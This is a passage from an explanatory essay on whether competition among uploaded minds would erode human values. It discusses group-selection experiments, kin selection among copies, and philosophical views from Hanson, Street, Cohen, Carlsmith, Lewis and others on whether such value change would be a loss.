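Finally, they ran an experiment in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, a participant received 10 euros and a new anonymous partner. Whatever the two contributed to a common pool grew by half, and they split the result equally. Someone who contributed nothing while her partner gave everything would finish with 17.50 euros, compared with 15 if both gave everything. The median contribution started at around 2 euros and fell to less than 1. In another version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair. The median contribution rose to over 6 euros and mostly stayed there. Afterwards, 67%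 of participants in the competitive version said others could be trusted, compared with 51% in the ordinary version. The published paper, *The origins of human prosociality* (2018), reports the same pattern in all four kinds of evidence.

The experiment shows that competition between groups can make people more cooperative, but no group died out or copied another. Competition changed which choice earned participants more money. If everyone else gave 10 euros, a participant who kept hers would cause her pair to lose and would finish with 10 euros instead of 15. Trust also rose as much when people saw generous contributions from rivals as when they saw them from partners. This suggests that they were learning what to expect from others, which doesn't require selection. Uploads in competing firms might become more trusting for the same reason, but that trust might fall if the competition eased.

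Competition within a group tends to reduce cooperation. Grosch, Ibañez and Viceisza (2022), in *Competition and prosociality*, had workers at a Ghanaian banana company assemble ballpoint pens. Some competed against a co-worker for pay, while others were paid for reaching a target. When winners earned much more than losers, the workers who competed became less generous and contributed less to a common pool, mainly because the winners gave less. When the pay gap was small, competition made no difference. The company decided not to introduce competitive pay.

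*The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* describes a small experiment in which participants decided how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. They returned about 40% when there was no competition, 37% when groups competed with each other, and 30% when members of the same group competed. Competition between groups was less harmful than competition within them, but it did not make participants more trustworthy than they were without competition.

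Whether competition among uploads favoured cooperation would therefore depend largely on whether employers copied individuals or whole teams. Copying the best lawyer in each team and deleting the rest would give teammates a very strong reason to undermine each other, whereas copying or deleting whole teams, as Hanson expects, would give them a reason to help each other.

### Critics and rival explanations

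The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that group selection adds an unnecessary level to the theory of natural selection. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich replies that biologists also study sexual selection separately, although it is part of natural selection, because doing so has proved useful. Some of this dispute is about how to describe the same change. In simple cases like the two law firms, biologists can describe it as selection between groups or as selection on individuals who tend to interact with others like themselves, and get the same answer either way.

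Other critics accept that better-organized groups often replace worse-organized ones but doubt that this explains much everyday cooperation. The evidence for conformity is weak. In experiments with games like the one in Paris, people often copy the highest earner, who is usually the most selfish player. They also tend to punish cheats when doing so might make the cheats treat them better in future, rather than just because someone broke a rule.

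Groups can also improve their rules without competing with each other. The fishers of Alanya, for example, took about ten years of trial and error to stop overfishing. Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham argue that self-interested people create cooperative institutions through bargaining and coercion.

A survey of 60 societies found that people everywhere approved of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and being brave. This is some evidence against the idea that punishment stabilizes norms more or less at random, although the survey may have found the same norms everywhere because groups with worse ones had already disappeared.

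*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that cultural practices probably change faster than selection can improve them. Large cultures often last for thousands of years and contain thousands of separate practices, so each practice has very little effect on whether the culture survives. Meanwhile, fashions, new technology and contact with neighbours keep changing the practices.

Kinship, reciprocity and reputation can explain a good deal of cooperation without competition between groups. People help relatives, who share their genes. They also help those who will return the favour, and they keep promises because others will hear about it if they don't. For instance, online marketplaces let strangers trade safely by publishing reviews. These explanations are compatible with competition between groups. A marketplace with reviews might replace one without them because it made better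 use of reputation.

To predict what uploads would be like, knowing which conditions would hold among them matters more than knowing which explanation of human history is right. Several of the objections would be weaker for uploads. A firm could copy its entire staff, so a new branch would begin with the old one's norms. Its members would be much more alike than members of any human culture, so F could be close to 1, and a norm could spread even if it helped the group only slightly more than it hurt those who followed it. Firms could also fail much faster than clans. If 16.7% of them failed every three months instead of every 25 years, half would be gone within a year.

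### Helping an identical copy

The biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. According to Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads if

r × B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. It is about 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for cousins. For an identical copy it is 1, so the rule reduces to B > C.

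Suppose helping someone costs an uploaded lawyer $100 worth of running time. Selection would favour helping a sibling only if the help were worth more than $200 to the sibling, and a cousin only if it were worth more than $800. It would favour helping a copy of herself if the help were worth more than $100 to the copy. A clan of copies could therefore share money, information and hardware much more freely than any human family.

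The rule describes what selection favours, but the first uploads might not feel inclined to help their copies. Identical twins have the same genes and still quarrel over money. Relatedness also depends on whether the recipient shares the tendency to help. A copy that an employer had edited to be selfish would accept help from the others and give none back, so clans would have a reason to keep checking that their members were still alike.

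Help between members lets a clan grow only if that help brings in hardware that another clan would have used. If a clan has room for exactly 1,000 copies, saving one member means deleting another, so the clan gains nothing.

The rule can also work against the individual copy. If deleting a tired lawyer would free hardware worth more to the clan than she is, selection would favour lawyers who agreed to be deleted. The human body is perhaps the best existing example of cooperation among near-identical copies. Trillions of cells work together for decades, and *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that only a few ever defect by becoming cancerous. The cells do this without affection, and the body discards them in huge numbers. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* finds that human societies have some features of such a higher-level organism, including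 specialized roles and members who depend on each other. A clan of copies might come to resemble such an organism much more closely than human societies do.

None of this gives a lawyer any reason to help someone outside her clan. Relatedness to a stranger is about zero, so selection would favour helping one only if the help eventually benefited her or her clan. People in the Kenyan study were least willing to cooperate with groups whose norms differed most from their own, which is a warning because upload clans could be extremely uniform inside and very different from each other. However, *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* mentions bonobos as a possible counterexample, because groups with different hunting habits still tolerate each other.

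### What a competitive clan would keep and what it would punish

Trust and honesty between colleagues would have a good chance of surviving, because they help a team, they take little time, and copies could easily check on each other. Honesty towards clients might survive too, because copies would share a reputation. If one lawyer cheated a client and the client told others, a million copies of her could lose work. But this protects clients only when they can find out that they were cheated. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* summarizes experiments in which competition made people more trustworthy when customers could identify reliable partners, along with other research suggesting that markets can weaken moral restraint. A clan might bill its clients honestly and still steal trade secrets when it could do so unnoticed, much as the Turkana protect each other's cattle and raid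 those of other groups.

Competition between groups would protect leisure only where rest or friendship helps a team work. If an afternoon of painting does nothing for the painter's colleagues, b is zero, and F × b can't exceed the cost however uniform the clan is. Loyalty to the group could reduce leisure further, because a lawyer who took time off would be letting down a million copies of herself.

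The effect of competition on dissent is harder to predict. A lawyer who objects to a reckless deal might save her firm. Copies of one person need such objections more than most groups do, because they share the same blind spots. But she might be right only once in ten years and slow down meetings every week. In most years, firms that silenced their critics would look slightly more efficient. Selection would preserve dissent only if it prevented large enough disasters, and did so before the critics were gone.

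Compassion for people who can offer nothing in return looks the most vulnerable. Tomasik expects cooperation among the powerful to persist and probably grow under competition, because it helps them succeed. But if Hanson is right that incomes will return to subsistence, Tomasik thinks concern for the powerless will probably fade, as a brief exception in a long history of selfishness.

The Kenyan herders provide a little evidence on the other side. Cultural difference caused the smallest drop in their willingness to help in the stories about sharing relief food with a hungry woman and taking an injured man to hospital. Handley and Mathew suggest that such people arouse more empathy, or that the Kenyan state has spread norms about helping them. Among uploads, the nearest equivalent might be a stranger who could no longer pay for her hardware, but keeping her running would take nearly everything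 the contract lawyer earns.

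## Whether value change driven by competition is a loss

If uploads stopped caring about strangers who could no longer pay for their hardware, most people alive today would call it a loss, though the uploads might call it the end of a sentimental habit. Selection theory can't settle this disagreement, because it predicts which values will spread, not which ones should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* treats these questions separately. Evolution might explain why people have moral beliefs without offering guidance about how to live, and what it implies about moral truth is a third question.

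### One worker and four standards

An employer might copy an uploaded lawyer over many rounds, selecting for a love of long hours. The resulting lawyer drafts contracts for eighteen hours a day, sleeps for six, and enjoys all of the work. She has no friends, doesn't want any, and would turn down an evening off. Alexander discusses a society of such workers in his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's book. People could judge the lawyer's life by at least four standards.

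Her life would probably look stunted to most people alive today. But Alexander concedes that it is hard to object to her on utilitarian grounds, since she is happy and utilitarians care only about welfare.

An uploaded worker and her million copies all say that their lives are good, and by the values of the people living then, they are. But their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence if the employer copied only candidates who liked the work schedule. If only one candidate in a hundred liked it, a survey of the workforce would still find 100% approval, because the other 99 were never copied. The worker's enjoyment may be real even so.

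A third standard is what people would value after learning the relevant facts and reflecting until their judgements were consistent with each other. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. The verdict depends on who does the reflecting. A present-day person might come to admire the lawyer's absorption in her work, or might pity her even more. The lawyer might start from her own values and find nothing to revise.

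Assadi gives some reasons to hope that reflection would lead people to agree. A socialist and a conservative, for example, may disagree mostly about what works, and could come to agree as social science improves. He also thinks that people who idealized their values in the same way might end up with the same values, but he accepts that different starting points could lead to different results. The lawyer's starting point is much further from the socialist's or the conservative's than theirs are from each other.

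If some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, everybody, including the lawyer, could be wrong about how good her life is. If pleasure is the only good, she has one of the best lives anyone has ever had, but if friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, her life is poor however much she likes it. Philosophers don't agree on how to find out which of these views is true.

### Hanson's case for listening to the future

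Hanson relies mostly on the second standard. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he says uploads' lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers', or farmers' from foragers'. He accepts that readers who reject the upload era may be true to their own core values, but he asks them first to look at it as its typical residents would: "See what they enjoy and what fills them with pride". He also wants readers to listen to those residents' criticisms of the present.

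This is good advice about how to form a judgement, but it doesn't determine what to conclude, and Hanson doesn't say that it does.

Hanson goes further in the more recent *Neo Social Darwinism*, arguing that anyone who wants to promote something long after their own death has to promote things now that will last or lead to other things that last. He says natural selection is the main account of what lasts, so people can use it to work out how to promote nearly anything. He compares people who care only about the present to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and will plausibly be dead in a few months.

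Critics often say that such arguments commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is good from what is natural. Hanson replies that this criticism applies equally to any other concrete claim about what has value. He also says that, strictly, he uses selection only as a means and leaves people's ends alone. That version avoids the fallacy, but it gives nobody a reason to approve of the lawyer, since someone who loves music could use Hanson's advice to try to prevent a world full of workers like her.

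Hanson adds that evolving well will "seem a lot like an ultimate end" to people who think this way, because humans are bad at telling very important means from ends. This is rather alarming for someone who cares about the original end. Suppose a woman who loves open inquiry founds a clan of uploads that prizes both inquiry and growth. Each generation drops a few of the debates that slow it down, until the clan is enormous and nobody in it argues about anything. The clan has followed Hanson's advice successfully, but the founder has lost the open inquiry she wanted.

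In 2026 Hanson urged people to make peace with Darwin, much as religious people urge others to make peace with God. He argued that evolution is too powerful to beat, and that any value someone might set against it also came from evolution. In his view, anything people love will last only if they combine it with other practices into a package that is adaptive overall. He also argued that today's shared values are not precious enough to justify a world government to protect them, because they are drifting so quickly.

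The claim about packages is plausible, and it is useful to people whose values barely make them less competitive. It is less useful to someone who values long afternoons of painting, because the package might be more adaptive without the painting. The point about drift seems weaker. If people's values have changed a lot since 1900, that is a reason to doubt that they will stay the same, but not much of a reason to think that kindness or free speech matters less.

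Alexander says he is infuriated by a related argument, which is roughly that my ancestors would have hated racial equality and secularism, and they were wrong, so I approve in advance of whatever my descendants come to value. He once read a science-fiction story set in an ordinary spacefaring future, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Alexander concludes that people stay cheerful about future values by considering only values slightly more progressive than their own. He credits Hanson with describing a future that would upset even these people.

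The appeal to history has another problem. If our ancestors were wrong to be horrified by us, then values can be better or worse by some standard, and uploads' values might be worse than ours. If they weren't wrong, their horror gives us no reason to distrust our own horror at uploads.

Alexander is more defiant. He is willing to grant that his values are provincial and arbitrary, but he replies that "they're my provincial arbitrary values" and would still make great sacrifices to defend them. This position is consistent and doesn't depend on moral truth. But it gives the lawyer no reason to agree with him, and she could defend her own values in the same words.

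### What winning proves

Nick Land approves of far more than Hanson does. As Alexander reads him, Land expects the economy to acquire a kind of agency, until growth determines where civilization goes. On this reading, Land welcomes the change even if it ends in what Alexander calls the Ascended Economy. Alexander warns that he may have misread Land, but thinks Land confuses a maximally efficient economy with God. Land has also argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself would outcompete one devoted to anything else. Even if he is right about which would win, that doesn't show the outcome would be good.

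Bostrom argues that winning is not a sign of merit. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that outcome would not be good. He thinks few people would openly defend the view that whatever wins is good, but he suspects that milder versions of it survive, such as deference to the natural order.

The plague example shows that fitness isn't enough to make an outcome good, but it doesn't show that the lawyer's success is bad, because she enjoys her life and a pathogen feels nothing. The example is therefore a stronger objection to Land's argument, which would apply equally well to an economy with nobody in it.

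Bostrom also points out that fitness depends partly on laws and institutions. The lawyer is extremely fit if employers may copy whomever they like. But if the law limits everyone to a ten-hour day, her desire to work another eight hours earns her nothing, and a colleague who paints in the evenings may do just as well. Bostrom therefore rejects describing such laws as "helping the weak and unfit". People choosing between the two laws can't decide by favoring the fittest, because their choice will help determine who the fittest are.

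### Whether human values have a better pedigree

Hanson's remark that our values also came from evolution suggests an argument from symmetry. Ancestors who loved their children left more descendants, just as uploaded lawyers who love drafting would be copied more often. If selection produced both sets of values, present people seem to have no grounds for using theirs as the standard.

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known account of what follows from the evolutionary origin of values. She points out that people nearly everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, to favour their own children and to return favours. They could in principle have thought the reverse, for instance that someone's kindness is a reason to harm that person, but creatures who thought so would have left few descendants. Had humans evolved to be more like social insects,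 they might have been much like the lawyer, feeling an overwhelming pull to serve the community and seeing their own survival as good only if it was useful.

Street thinks this history is a serious problem for moral realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of everyone's attitudes. Realists have to say whether selection had anything to do with those truths. If it didn't, evolved values could match them only by luck, just as a boat pushed around by wind and tides could reach Bermuda only by luck. On this view, careful reflection can't solve the problem, because people can assess one value only by relying on others, and selection has contaminated all of them.

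The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive truths about value, which Street calls the tracking account. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested something like it to her, comparing humans' ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Judging that they should return favours led people to do so, which helped them survive whether or not the judgement was true.

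Her own solution is to give up realism. On the kind of view she sketches, what is good for people to do depends on which of their values would survive scrutiny in light of their other values, wherever those values came from. For example, selection made people think that broken bones are bad, but the judgement holds up when they examine it, so on this view broken bones are bad.

If Street is right, the symmetry argument doesn't support the conclusion the lawyer's defenders draw from it. Present people can know that selection gave them their love of music, still endorse it, and judge by their own values that a world without music would be worse. The lawyer needn't be neutral either, and no independent fact makes her wrong. A realist who accepted the sceptical half of the dilemma would have to distrust both sides' values, and so would have no reason to defer to hers.

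Realists have several replies, with different consequences for the lawyer. Artiga (2015) argues in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. Even if he is right, that account is about human ancestors. An employer who selects for output has no obvious reason to favour minds that perceive moral truth, so a realist who accepts the account could trust human values more than the lawyer's.

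Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If it is true, evolution led people towards a truth by making them value pleasure, without giving them any special ability to detect what is good. If it is false, people are badly wrong about value, and a realist can admit that. Either way, he concludes, Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. If pleasure is usually good, the lawyer's pleasure would count in her favour.

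Another reply is that Street's argument proves too much. As *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) explains, many people think that if it disproves objective reasons for action, it also disproves objective reasons for belief, a conclusion they consider absurd. Street thinks her argument can extend to beliefs, so she would not consider this a refutation. The reply is a bigger problem for someone who dismisses human values just because selection produced them, since selection also produced the reasoning behind evolutionary theory.

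Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, rejects two attempts by realists to save part of morality. One is Michael Huemer's argument that societies have converged on liberal values because people came to recognize that these are objectively correct. Cofnas thinks self-interest explains much of the trend, and adds that prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier for people to empathize with each other. If he is right, an economy of poor uploads could reverse the trend without anyone having found a flaw in liberalism.

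Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend a single principle, universal benevolence, which says that everyone has a reason to maximize the welfare of all sentient beings impartially. They argue that natural selection can't explain why anyone believes this, so evolution can't discredit it. Cofnas replies that every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief is speculative, and that he can offer one for this belief too. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, indifference to strangers among uploads would be wrong, but the happy lawyer might be acceptable.

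Cofnas's own account of early morality suggests one way the two histories differ. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that majority coalitions in early human bands deliberately imposed rules that served the common good, and that this shaped the human conscience. If he is right, many human norms came from people who had to live under them, whereas the lawyer's values came from an employer who didn't have to work her hours. That is some reason to expect human norms to suit the people who hold them, though it doesn't show that the norms are true.

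### Where a value came from and whether its holder endorses it

Someone who learns that she loves her daughter because of kin selection will probably go on loving her just as much, but she may decide to resist her contempt for foreigners if she learns that selection produced that too. Street uses a similar example of a man who thinks he has reason to treat an out-group worse, and says he is mistaken if that judgement would not survive reflection. The love and the contempt have the same kind of origin, so origin alone can't distinguish them.

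The lawyer could take the same test. Someone could tell her that an employer picked her lineage out of a billion candidates because long hours were profitable, and then ask whether she still wants to work long hours. If she thought about it and said yes, her answer would deserve some weight, but much less if the employer had also selected against the habit of asking such questions.

Copying would allow a better test. An experimenter could give one of the lawyer's copies a year of friends, music and free afternoons, then ask which life she preferred. A human volunteer could spend a year with the lawyer's tastes and schedule. John Stuart Mill proposed trusting people who have experienced both of two pleasures, and the copy and the volunteer would both qualify. If they agreed, that would be fairly strong evidence about which life is better. But each might just prefer the life they had tried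 last, and a copy who could no longer enjoy company would find the year tedious and be a poor judge of friendship.

This test also distinguishes two kinds of value change. People who give up a value because of an argument or an experience can usually say what they learned. A population whose values change only because some members leave more copies may have learned nothing. The lawyer's predecessors, for example, kept their love of music but stopped getting copied.

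### Reasons to keep what people already value

A person might regret the change while admitting that the lawyer's life is as good as a musician's. In his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with somewhat better ones. Few people would trade an old friend for a new one who was slightly wittier. Cohen thought it reasonable to feel the same way about some institutions and practices.

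The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that to value something is, in part, to see reasons to preserve it. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he imagines people learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their own deaths. He expects many of them to lose interest in projects such as cancer research, although the disaster won't shorten their lives. If he is right, much of what people do today depends on someone being there to continue it. The lawyer would continue contract law, but a jazz musician who learned that all her successors would be like the lawyer might lose interest in her music in much the same way.

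Reasons to conserve can be outweighed, and on their own they may not require much. A few thousand uploads who played jazz, supported by an owner's savings, would keep the tradition alive. Hanson's "rich but marginalized lineage" might therefore satisfy someone who thinks like Cohen, though not Bostrom. Also, once the lawyer's way of life had existed for a thousand years, her descendants would have the same kind of reason to protect it from the next change.

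### How small a change could ruin the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that losing even one part of human values could ruin everything. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes his line that "A single blow and all value shatters". One of Yudkowsky's examples is a future whose inhabitants keep consciousness and happiness but lose boredom, so they might replay one perfect experience forever. The lawyer is close to this if she can delight as much in her millionth confidentiality clause as in her first.

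Carlsmith traces the idea to an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it hard enough. Pursuing one goal can ordinarily serve another but stop doing so at the extremes. At the call centres in the BT study, happier workers sold more, so an employer who wanted sales had some reason to care about happiness. An employer who can search through a billion people and a thousand edits for the highest sales may find a worker whose sales no longer depend on being happy.

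Carlsmith doesn't think this proves that every small difference is fatal, and he points out that the argument applies to humans too. Several of his friends would be content with endless repetition of an ideal experience, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would also ruin the future. Carlsmith asks whether most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other, referring to the stock example of an AI with worthless goals that turns everything into paperclips. Taken far enough, the reasoning would make someone distrust their future self, who might read a book and change slightly.

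He thinks plenty of humans would do much better than paperclips. If that is right, value can't be as fragile as the simplest version of the argument implies, and some changes in uploads' values would be tolerable. On most views, it would still be the kind of loss Yudkowsky describes if uploads stopped being conscious, but a weaker taste for sport probably wouldn't be.

### Who would be doing the shaping

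Preventing values from changing raises its own problem. Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* discusses C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*, which imagines a generation with enough scientific power to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis calls the few people who would make this decision the "conditioners", and argues that they would put billions of people under the rule of a few hundred rather than free humanity from nature.

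Lewis, who believed in an objective morality, contrasts two ways of passing on values. Old birds teach young ones to fly because flying is what birds do, whereas a poultry-keeper shapes young birds for purposes they know nothing about. A father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country is like the old bird if he believes it, and like the poultry-keeper if he doesn't and only finds such sons useful.

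The lawyer's employer fits the second description almost exactly. A government that used its power to fix today's values in every future upload might fit it too, especially if its members thought of those values as mere preferences. Carlsmith takes Lewis's worry seriously, though he finds the reasoning sloppy in places. He thinks that if there is moral truth, it is extremely important that people stay able to notice it. This is an equally good reason to avoid locking in present values and to avoid breeding minds who never wonder whether they should be doing something else.

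Under competition, some people would still shape the values of many others. Hanson expects copies of about a thousand people to do most of the work, so whoever chose those thousand would influence the values of perhaps a trillion minds. Lewis's complaint about tyranny fits these choosers less well, because they would be making individual hiring decisions without meaning to shape the future, but the trillion minds would have no more say than if someone had chosen their values deliberately.

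### Value erosion and futures nobody chose

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently and drastically reduces how good the future can be. Assadi explains that this would count as an existential risk on Bostrom's definition, which covers lasting damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction. The resulting future could still be good. Suppose, for illustration, that the world today is worth 1, the best achievable future is worth 1,000, and competition leads to a future worth 50. That future would be fifty times better than today's world but 95% less valuable than the best achievable one.

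In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly distinguishes between avoiding futures worth roughly nothing and turning a future in which humanity survives into a truly great one. Compared with a truly great future, a society of contented lawyers could be a great loss even if every one of them was glad to exist. Someone who compared it with the present, or with extinction, might call it a success. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and his critics seems to be about which comparison to make.

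Assadi describes an "evolutionary future" that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not involve any such loss. He notes that evolutionary processes largely produced the present world, which contains many good things. Most foragers would probably not have chosen farming, but it eventually led to cities and modern medicine.

Competition sometimes produces good things, but Assadi argues that fitness and goodness are different properties and that it would be strange to assume they always go together. If the best futures are far better than the merely good ones, most of the possible value could be lost even with a fairly strong link between fitness and goodness.

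A chosen future could also be worse than an unchosen one. The same lawyer might exist because the world's governments had debated and agreed to let employers breed workers like her. By Assadi's definition, that future would not be evolutionary, but it would be no better for her or anyone else.

He is cautious about trying to prevent value erosion. He judges how tractable the problem is by how much the best realistic effort would reduce the risk. If it could reduce the risk only from 30% to 29%, the effort might be better spent elsewhere. He suspects the reduction would be small, because the people most worried about value erosion tend to think that competition matters more than anyone's decisions, which would include their own. Some remedies also carry risks, such as a world government becoming a tyranny.
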